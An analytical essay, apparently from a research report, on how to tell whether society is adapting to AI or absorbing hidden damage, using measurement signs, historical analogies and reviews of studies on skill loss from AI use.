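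The way they chose communities also limits what the trends can show. They picked the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then collected earlier posts from the same communities. This works well for finding new problems but poorly for finding complaints that faded, because a community that was full of complaints in early 2025 and had gone quiet by May 2026 was less likely to be included.

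## Which observable signs separate adaptation from absorbed damage?

A Reddit community that stops complaining about AI may have solved its problem or given up on it, and you can't tell which from its posts alone. Eight other signs can help, though each can mislead. Most rely on things people can count or test, such as scores, victims, staff and recovery times.

### Results on a fixed yardstick

A company could test whether its customer-service chatbot has improved by asking it the same 500 questions every January and marking the answers by the same guide. This is a fixed yardstick, a test whose content and pass mark don't change. If the chatbot gets fewer answers wrong, the service has improved. If it gets as many wrong as before but complaints have halved, customers have probably lowered their standards.

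Tracking harm over time requires a consistent threshold as much as consistent measurements. American officials repeatedly lowered the threshold for elevated blood lead in children, so the number of children counted as having elevated levels could have risen even as lead levels fell. Keeping the original readings makes it possible to apply any single threshold to every year.

Publishers of intelligence tests periodically reset the scale to keep the average at 100, which would hide a loss shared by the whole population. The psychologist James Flynn avoided this problem by comparing performance on old and new versions, and found that Americans gained about three points a decade between 1932 and 1978. Leaded petrol spread during the same decades and lowered children's scores, but something else, perhaps better schooling or nutrition, raised them by more. Rising scores on an unchanged test therefore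 show only that any harm was smaller than the improvements over the same period. To find the harm, researchers need a comparison group with less exposure.

Tests also become less reliable over time. If the 500 questions leak, the chatbot's developer may train on them, and the score will rise without customers getting better service.

### Harm per use

Three things determine how many cases of a harm reach the authorities:

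reported cases = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Suppose that police receive 100 reports of voice-cloning fraud in both 2024 and 2027, while the number of scam calls quadruples. The steady number of reports could have at least two explanations.

| | Scam calls | Calls that succeed | Victims | Victims who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
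| 2027, if people have learned to spot the calls | 4 million | 0.025% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2027, if victims have stopped bothering to report | 4 million | 0.1% | 4,000 | 2.5% | 100 |

The police can tell the two versions of 2027 apart only if someone estimates the number of calls or surveys the public about both reported and unreported fraud.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate the same three quantities in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. In one case, they estimate that Americans raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of failures rose by about 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues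 label this trend "Mitigating", and warn that the label can apply even when harm is large and growing.

Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while estimated failures grew only 1.7-fold. By those estimates, a failure was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025 as in 2024. Some of that increase comes from what the database counted, since only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and the others were safety tests or general warnings. Someone who judged by the raw count would have thought the problem had grown sixfold.

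The estimates are also fragile because they rest mostly on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot in both years, so their exposure estimate changes only with the number of users. They took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which may go wrong more often than ordinary ones. Allowing for these uncertainties, they give "Mitigating" a probability of 59%, with a 32% probability that the data are too weak to classify.

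A rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose 100,000 vulnerable people use a companion chatbot and it seriously harms 50 of them. Then 900,000 casual users join, and it seriously harms 9 of them. The rate drops from 50 per 100,000 users to about 6, but the vulnerable users are no safer than before. Deliberate attacks may have no usable rate, because criminals don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams for this reason.

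### The cost of staying safe

Rates leave out people who have given up the activity. In the British case, researchers detected this withdrawal by asking how many children still went to school alone. The equivalent for AI is to record what people have stopped doing because of it, and how much time and money they spend on precautions. If a harm falls while people carry on as before, without spending much more time or money on precautions, they have adapted.

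Suppose a bank requires its staff to call customers back before making large transfers, and fraud losses fall by £3 million a year. If 2,000 employees each spend a quarter of an hour a day on these calls, that takes 125,000 hours over 250 working days, which costs £2.5 million at £20 an hour. The bank's net gain is only £0.5 million a year, not counting the customers' time.

These costs can last for decades. According to travel survey figures in *A decade of child pedestrian safety in England*, the share of children under 16 who walked to school fell from 49% around 1999 to 43% in 2017, partly because of worries about traffic. The costs can also be delayed. The Nuffield Foundation's *Independent mobility and child development* suggests that withholding independence may only postpone the risk until children are older. A child who first crosses a main road alone at twelve has had less practice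 than one who started at eight, so some of the deaths avoided among eight-year-olds could occur four years later.

People give things up for many reasons, so this sign can lead us to blame the wrong cause. Many people, for example, had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers before voice cloning was cheap. It helps to ask people what they would start doing again if the danger disappeared, though self-reports can be unreliable. Some avoidance is also harmless, since few people wish they still answered those calls.

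### Performance without AI

Suppose an office worker's reports scored 70 out of 100 before she used AI, and now score 85 with AI but only 55 without it. If she does a share *f* of her work without AI, her average is 85 − 30*f*, which falls below 70 only when *f* is more than (85 − 70) / (85 − 55) = 0.5. Hardly anyone with a subscription does more than half of their work without AI, so by this measure a large loss of skill barely matters.

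The calculation treats each person's bad days as separate. Suppose 100 people at an emergency call centre each scored 70 before AI, and now score 85 with it and 55 on the 5 of 250 working days when they lose access. If those days differ from person to person, about two people are without AI at any time and their colleagues can cover for them. If everyone depends on one provider, they all drop to 55 on the same five days. The yearly average is 84.4 in both cases, but if the centre cannot cope when its daily average falls below 60, shared outages make it fail on five days a year, up from none before AI. These outages outweigh the 15-point gain on the other 245 days only if each point lost matters more than 49 times as much as a point gained. That weight is plausible for emergency calls but far too high for a marketing department.

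The 85 may also be too high if the markers missed some of the AI's errors. If an unnoticed serious error makes a report worthless, the true average falls below 70 once about 18% of reports contain one (15/85). If each such error also does damage equal to the value of ten good reports, 1.6% is enough (15/935). Spotting these errors depends on the worker's own judgement, so a worker whose unaided skill has dropped may do worse even while using the AI. This is less of a concern with more reliable AI systems, some of which now have error rates well below both thresholds on routine work.

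A test on the first day without AI overstates the loss because it also measures the shock of losing familiar tools. If the worker's score climbs from 55 to 66 after three weeks of practice, the break-even share rises from 50% to 79%. Researchers should test people more than once. They also need a score from before AI or a comparison group, since a score of 55 doesn't show a loss if the worker never did better.

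### Stocks as well as flows

A household that lives on its savings can look comfortable for years. Spending is a flow, measured over a period, and savings are a stock, measured at a given moment. Most statistics about AI measure flows, such as output, fraud losses or complaints.

Famine researchers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to predict food crises by watching how poor households coped. *Are Coping Strategies a Cop Out?* (Davies, 1993) explains a distinction drawn by Alex de Waal, who studied the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, Sudan. Non-erosive coping brings in extra income and leaves the household's means of living intact, while erosive coping uses them up. A farmer who finds casual work and a farmer who sells the ox that pulls his plough can both feed their families this month, but only the first can plant as usual next year.

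De Waal also found that people in Darfur chose to go hungry in order to keep their assets. A family that ate little may therefore have been protecting its future, while one that ate normally may have been using up the assets it would need later. Appearances can mislead at firms too. A publisher flooded with AI-written manuscripts might pay its editors overtime to read them and end up with tired editors and complaints. Another might let software sort the manuscripts and stop training new editors. Its costs would fall and its office would be calm, but it would be losing its supply of trained editors.

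Davies doubted that outsiders could read such signs easily. Some communities in the Sahel eat wild foods every year, so a meal that signals a crisis in one village is routine in another. Someone who goes hungry to keep her animals looks the same as someone who has already sold them all. Davies recommended recording how many people use a strategy compared with a normal year, whether it works, how long they could keep it up, and whether they abandon it when conditions improve. She also warned that a system for monitoring coping can hide a collapse, because it is built on the assumption that people are coping.

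Economists have a way to add up gains and losses in different stocks. Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler (2003), in *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development*, proposed a comprehensive measure of wealth as an index of whether a society can sustain well-being across generations. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

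change in wealth = p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + … + rΔt

Each K is a stock, such as machinery, forests, education or health, and ΔK is the change in it. Each p is a shadow price, the amount one more unit of that stock would add to the well-being of people now and in the future. The last term covers improvements that arrive with time, such as new technology. For small changes, well-being across generations rises exactly when this sum is positive.

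The result depends heavily on which stocks the economist includes. Arrow and colleagues applied the method to five countries for the years 1995 to 2000. In China and India, new buildings and machinery made up for the loss of natural resources per person. In Venezuela, wealth per person fell unless the calculation included improvements in health. Health was worth more than twice as much as all the other stocks combined. The economists derived its price largely from estimates of how much money people accept to risk their lives, such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs.

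Applying the formula to AI means putting a price on the skills people lose. Suppose a software firm uses AI to add £2 million worth of code, while the number of engineers who could repair its systems unaided falls from ten to four. If each engineer's knowledge is worth £200,000 as a reserve, the firm has lost £1.2 million and is £0.8 million ahead. At £500,000 each, it has lost £3 million and is £1 million behind. The price should rise as such engineers become scarce, so using a single price for all six losses will probably understate the damage. But if AI systems will soon repair anything that breaks, including each other, the engineers' knowledge is worth little and the firm is right to let it go. The formula can't show which forecast is correct, but using it requires the firm to count the loss of the engineers' knowledge.

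### How quickly things return to normal

A group that has used up its reserves may still do well until something goes wrong, and then take longer to recover. The simplest model of recovery has one equation:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

Here x is the present condition, x* is normal, and k is the recovery rate. The distance from normal shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is the time since the shock. The distance halves in about 10 days if k is 0.5 a week, and in about seven weeks if k is 0.1.

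In theory, k falls towards zero as some systems approach a tipping point, where a small push would send them into a different state. Scientists call this critical slowing down. It should be visible even between large shocks, because small disturbances linger and pile up. In the example, the correlation between one week and the next rises from 0.61 to 0.90, and the variance increases fivefold.

The best evidence from a human society comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Tree rings in old timbers show how many trees the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest cut for building each year over eight centuries. During that time their societies went through five upheavals, abandoning established settlements and ways of life. Before four of the five, each year's tree-cutting had come to resemble the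 previous year's more closely. Scheffer and colleagues estimate the probability of this pattern arising by chance at about 0.4%. Drought alone does not explain the upheavals, since other years were just as poor for maize but brought no upheaval.

However, tree-cutting is an indirect measure of a society's health, and every period in the study ended in an upheaval, so the study can't show how often slowing down occurs when no upheaval follows. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues had calm periods to compare, and they found no slowing down before the major crashes in five American and European stock markets. Variance did rise before the crashes, but seven of its sixteen strong rises in 115 years of the Dow Jones index were false alarms. They suggest that the shocks had grown stronger, while the market's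 ability to recover had not weakened.

*Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a system whose parts influence one another unequally can produce the full set of warning signs of a tipping point while far from one. Many social systems have this structure, since some people or firms have far more influence than others. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) notes that some abrupt shifts happen without the system first becoming slower to recover from disturbances.

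A study of beehives illustrates these doubts. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal helps predict which colonies will die. In their models, colony collapse was the kind of change the theory covers, but detecting the signal took longer and more frequent readings than beekeepers normally have. In real hives they found the expected trends, but these barely separated colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better guide. If the method predicts poorly even in beehives full of thermometers, it is unlikely to work on AI's effects on society, for which most records are annual and only a few years long.

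Measuring recovery directly is more promising. A hospital could switch off its AI system for a day every six months and record how long the staff take to clear the backlog afterwards. If that time grows from one day to four, with similar patient numbers, the hospital is becoming less able to cope. Recovery has to mean returning to the level of service from before the first drill, because a hospital that has come to accept longer queues will otherwise seem to recover faster.

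### Who bears the cost

Averages can hide a loss that falls mostly on new recruits. Suppose a firm has 90 experienced employees who score 80 when working without AI, and 10 recruits who score 60. Some years later the experienced staff still score 80, but new recruits score only 40, because AI now does the simple tasks that recruits used to learn from. The firm's average has dropped from 78 to 76, which few managers would notice. If the recruits never catch up, the average will reach 60 when they make up half the staff. A manager who tracked recruits' scores separately could see the problem years earlier.

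The fair comparison is between recruits now and recruits at the same stage before AI, since beginners have always done worse than experienced colleagues. It can still mislead if the firm has started hiring different people, or if recruits have become good at something the old test doesn't measure. It also leaves out people the firm would once have hired but no longer does.

A loss to one group can be a gain to another. Davies cites research showing that in famines, richer households benefited by buying the animals and labour of poorer ones at depressed prices. Total wealth in the village might have changed little. Similarly, a company's customers may gain from cheap AI translation while the translators lose their living, and the net effect doesn't show how the translators are doing. Researchers should therefore publish results by age, income and experience alongside the average. With enough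 groups, though, some will look worse by chance, so researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results.

### Whether the change can be undone

Before it is clear whether a change does harm, it helps to know how hard it would be to reverse. A firm can test this by measuring how long a few employees take to regain their former standard when they return to the old way of working. Recovery time may depend on how many experts remain. Suppose each expert can train two people a year, and each trainee can teach others the year after. A firm with 20 experts would have more than 100 in two years, while a firm with two would need four years. Each departure therefore lengthens recovery only a little until the last expert leaves, after which the firm can't recover without outside help.

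Removing a cause doesn't always remove its effects. When the United States reduced the lead in petrol, the lead in people's blood fell within a few years, but children already harmed by it had still missed out on schooling. A loss can also perpetuate itself. British parents may hesitate to let a child out even on a street with slower traffic, because no other children are playing there.

Whether a change can be reversed is a better guide to how cautious to be than to whether society has adapted. An irreversible change isn't necessarily harmful, since few people want the art of the epic singers back. A change that is easy to reverse in principle may also be permanent in practice if nobody pays to reverse it.

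### The signs applied to three known cases

We already know how three cases turned out. Leaded petrol did great damage, British children became safer on the roads partly because they had less freedom, and calculators did little harm. The table shows the impression each sign would have given and whether it would have been right.

| Sign | Leaded petrol | Child road deaths | Calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
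| Fixed yardstick | Wrong: intelligence scores rose | Misleading: deaths nearly halved from 1971 to 1990 | Right: pencil-and-paper skills held up |
| Harm per use | Wrong: the public suffered few obvious poisonings | Half right: deaths per mile walked fell, but by less than deaths per child | Nothing obvious to count |
| Cost of staying safe | Wrong: people didn't avoid a danger they couldn't see | Right: far fewer children went to school alone | Right: the main cost was time spent on written arithmetic |
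| Performance without the tool | Does not apply | Nobody tested how well children handled traffic alone | Right: pupils managed without calculators |
| Stocks | Right: lead built up in teeth and bones | Right: fewer children had experience of the streets | Right: schools kept their teachers and lessons |
| Speed of recovery | No data | No data | No data |
| Newcomers | Right: children with more lead did worse at school | Right: the young lost their freedom | Possible false alarm: nine- and ten-year-olds did worse |
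| Reversibility | Mixed: blood lead fell, lost schooling remained | Mixed: streets can change, but a childhood can't be repeated | Right: schools could easily have gone back |

Leaded petrol would have passed the tests of a fixed standard, harm per use and the burden of staying safe, so someone who combined all three would still have wrongly concluded that society was adapting. Child road safety would have looked like a plain success to anyone who counted only deaths. Researchers who looked only at Grade 4 could have condemned calculators because of one bad result.

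Stocks perform best in the table, partly because of hindsight. Nobody in 1925 was collecting children's teeth, and a researcher who tracked hospital beds or the strength of the workforce would have found nothing wrong. Tracking stocks works only if someone guesses correctly what is being used up.

Three cases are also too few to rank the signs, especially since two of them involved serious losses. Someone who called every new technology harmful would have been right about those two. A fairer test would include many more cases like calculators, scored by people who didn't yet know how each one turned out.

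## Do people keep their skills when they work with AI?

How well people perform without AI is the sign that researchers have tested most directly. They let one group use an AI system, take it away, and compare that group with people who worked without AI throughout. Researchers don't have to wait for hindsight, because an experiment can finish within an hour. But an hour may be too short to show what years of AI use do to a skill.

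### Fraction problems with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half could consult GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, in a panel beside the question. The researchers had given the model every problem and solution in advance, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

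People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

A flaw in the design favoured this result. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. If a quarter of the AI group also couldn't do fractions and solved only 10% of the final problems, the rest of the group would have solved about 73%, almost as many as the people without AI. The first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

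For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and gave them three easy problems before the assistant appeared. They used those scores to decide whom to drop, and this time lost 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a side panel of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, in case the sudden change of screen put people off. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a gap about a third the size of the earlier one. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be chance.

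The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Only 168 people remained in the analysis, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant. The loss was concentrated among those who mainly asked for answers.

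| Main use of the assistant | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped | Change from own score on the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | down 11 points |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | up 5 points |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% | up 11 points |
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | up 1 point |

These people chose how to use the assistant, so we can't tell from the table whether asking for answers caused the whole difference. The 37 who ignored the assistant did much better than people who never had one, though both groups worked unaided. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly, but those problems are a crude measure of ability.

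Part of the gap may come from missed practice, since people without AI did 11 more fraction problems themselves before the final test. That doesn't explain why people who asked the AI for answers fell below their own earlier scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just received instant answers come to find ordinary effort slow and tiring, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. In these experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist, and less than someone sitting an exam would have.

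### Learning with AI

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied roughly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the pupils who could use the language model GPT-4 freely did 48% better in maths practice than pupils without it, then 17% worse in an exam they sat alone. A version of the chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions largely removed the harm, according to Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

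Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small trial with programmers who were learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, those who had AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, add that AI assistance weakened conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging (finding and fixing faults). Programmers need these abilities to check code that AI has written. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work.

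Contractor and Reyes found no loss in their own trial. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of those students did, mostly to have ideas explained. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI averaged 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The essays they then wrote unaided also received slightly higher marks, although that difference could be due to chance.

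The fixed time probably matters because students in this trial couldn't use AI to finish early and leave, so they spent less time writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many would finish early. The test also covered facts and ideas, which a chatbot can explain well, whereas learning fractions takes practice.

Contractor and Reyes classified 9% of the AI users, about seven people by rough arithmetic, as having AI do the work. These students' first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, a very large lead. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they scored slightly below that group. Seven people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the pattern in Liu's experiments and in the programming trial.

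Contractor and Reyes also collected 24 estimates from 14 other studies of AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up seven or eight places in a class of 100. However, many of these studies test systems that teachers or researchers have adapted for teaching, while students mostly use ordinary chatbots. Ordinary chatbots may therefore harm learning even if the adapted systems improve it.

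Steering people towards better habits with AI sometimes helps them learn. In six experiments, researchers randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool, for instance by making it withhold answers or by requiring them to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of them. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a guided tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam marks.

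Adults outside education can also show no loss of skill after working with AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to diagnose a company's problem from several documents and write to their boss about it. AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. Straight afterwards, without AI, those who had used it were no worse at explaining the cause of the problem than those who hadn't, and the less educated did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so someone could do well by remembering what the AI had told her and still be unable to diagnose another company's problem.

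Wu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish losing a skill from learning it more slowly. They had 124 people arrange six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. During the middle of the session, one group could buy cheap hints, another could buy more expensive ones, and a third had none. Each hint revealed where one object belonged.

Between the first and last parts of the session, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in every group, by 1.95 without hints, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. In the last part, when nobody had hints, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never been offered hints. The differences in improvement are small enough to be chance. If they are real, the hints slowed learning but left no group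 worse than when it started. Improvement also depended on how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help, and after Wu and colleagues accounted for that, the number of hints made no difference.

Experts may also learn from AI when beginners do not. According to Contractor and Reyes, David Autor and colleagues (2026) found that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to notice what was good in a draft.

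### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

Experienced professionals, unlike students, already have the skill and could lose it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres for three months before AI software arrived and three months after, counting only the colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall.

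*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) sets out the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but patients can differ in other ways, such as why they were examined. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so a busier clinic could have caused the fall. It included only nineteen doctors.

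Critics also note that two other measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It would be easier to reconcile if both had fallen by amounts too small for the study to detect.

The Polish researchers defended their result in The Hospitalist by noting that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The decline was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance would also produce a larger decline in those centres, because a centre that happens to find unusually many adenomas in one three-month period will usually find fewer in the next.

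A Norwegian trial comes closest to a replication. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
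|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards their rate was almost the same as before, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is about what chance would produce.

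The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. This overlaps with the Polish study's range, in which the smallest fall is 1.6 points. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, one only 14, and others may have improved simply because two years had passed.

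Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the software away for good, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Doctors who switch between the two may look less carefully on days when the software isn't marking the screen, and recover once they work without it all the time. If so, the Polish study measured a lapse in attention that practice can repair, which is less worrying than a lost skill but would still matter to patients whose adenomas were missed in the meantime.

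A third study, from Japan, covered 53 doctors and 4,712 procedures over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the procedures they did without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a modest loss. Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of this skill look unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

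### What happens when AI disappears

Trattner distinguishes two quantities that people easily confuse. In simplified form:

tool-removal cost = score today with AI − score today without AI

lasting effect = later unaided score after practising with AI − later unaided score after practising another way

Suppose one group of fact-checkers trained with AI and another trained without it, and both now score 90 with AI and 70 without it. Each group loses 20 points when the tool is removed, but training with AI has done no lasting harm. If the group that trained without AI instead scored 78 unaided, the lasting effect of training with AI would be a score 8 points lower. The AI-trained group might still have improved since it began, but by less than the other group. Outages and bans give some evidence of the immediate drop, but measuring the lasting effect requires a comparison group.

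On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using records of more than 8,000 people on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They report that Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two business days and then returned to normal.

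That figure covers only the chance that a user published a release, a finished version that others can download, on a given day. Among users who listed a company or other organisation, that chance averaged about 2.4%, and the ban cut it by about 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site did not fall significantly, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect. The economists made eight such comparisons for those two days, and only this one gave a result clearly different from zero. The ban may well have had some effect, but it did not halve Italian programmers' productivity.

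The quick recovery could mean that programmers managed well without ChatGPT, which had been public for only four months. Kreitmeir and Raschky think it more likely that programmers lost time finding ways around the ban and then carried on as before. Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can make a user seem to be in another country, rose after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. In that case, the recovery doesn't show how well programmers worked without AI.

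The searches and the Tor figures describe whole countries, so they can't show whether the programmers who recovered were the ones who got round the ban. Comparing programmers who got round it with those who didn't would help. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which the same economists found that the ban widened experienced users' lead over less experienced ones. This would make sense if people with more skill of their own coped better. The 2023 analysis fits that explanation less well, since the drop in releases came mainly from people with older accounts and people with few followers.

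In a diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, to work without them for four days. Some put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. Others worked overtime because they had underestimated how long tasks would take. One stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had avoided because they didn't want to burden others, and two of them found it more useful than asking AI.

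These responses make quick recovery harder to interpret. Someone who postpones her work will catch up soon after the tool returns, so a yearly total won't show the interruption, and someone who lowers her standards will send as many emails as before. A bank or a hospital can't always do either, so the same interruption would do more harm there.

Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that work had been reorganised around AI, and caution against treating them as lost skill. But all ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Neither view has been tested. Some participants had never done certain tasks without AI, so they had no earlier skill to lose. The researchers also chose the ten for their dependence on AI, so the sample can't represent office workers in general. The participants also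 reported benefits from the four days, including a clearer grasp of their own work and more pride in it.

### From an hour to several years

A long study isn't necessarily better evidence than a short one. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys taken over six months at a German university campus. The share of people using AI for routine work rose from 19.0% (4 of 21) in the first survey to 65.2% (15 of 23) in the last. These are small groups, and even the middle survey had only 36 people. Some people dropped out and others joined, so each survey covered a partly different group. The participants were volunteers from a campus where AI was already familiar, and there was no comparison group. The surveys may correctly show that AI use was spreading there, but they can't show how it affected anyone's skills.

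Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Trattner reports that after pupils took up AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. Pupils chose when to start using AI, so the estimate assumes that the marks of users and non-users would otherwise have changed in similar ways. That assumption would fail if pupils turned to AI because they were already falling behind. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as non-users did just as well in exams.

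*Faster Completion, Less Learning* similarly concludes that AI reduced both the time pupils spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. It draws on millions of records from a commercial maths platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The analysis relies on AI being able to solve some problems more easily than others, and on pupils being able to use it more freely when unsupervised.

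The short trials and the long records both suggest that learners learn less when AI shortens the work, but mostly not when they spend the same time and effort. The short trials are good evidence of this cause because they assign AI at random. The long records show that the effect can last long enough to lower an entrance exam mark, which an hour-long trial can't show.

We can't estimate the effect of a year of AI use by multiplying a six-point loss in one session by 250 working days. If the loss comes from people trying less after getting easy answers, it may be gone by the next morning, and a year of use would leave them no worse off than one session did. If it comes from missed practice, it could grow for as long as other people are still improving through practice, then shrink if the AI users start practising too. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results fit either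 explanation. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, which is better, but their students had used AI for only one 35-minute assignment.

Skills that people already have may fade differently. The closest long-running comparison is aviation, where pilots have flown with automation for decades. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots' manual flying had held up well, but that they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Most AI trials test routine problems with known answers, and the ability to solve those may be what people keep longest. After five years with AI, an office worker could still write a decent report unaided but be much worse at noticing when its figures couldn't be right.

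AI systems have also changed since most of these trials. The Argentine participants used GPT-4.1 in a chat window and still had to judge its suggestions and assemble a reply. Current AI agents can read the documents, find the problem and send the email themselves. The trials found that people kept or gained the most skill when they put in effort, so the results may overstate how well people keep their skills when using tools that require almost no effort. But better systems may also explain things better to anyone who asks.

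Longer trials would help, but they are getting harder to run. A comparison group has to work without AI for months, and some of METR's developers already refused to do so even for a single task.

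## Are fakes, junk text and software flaws being contained or tolerated?

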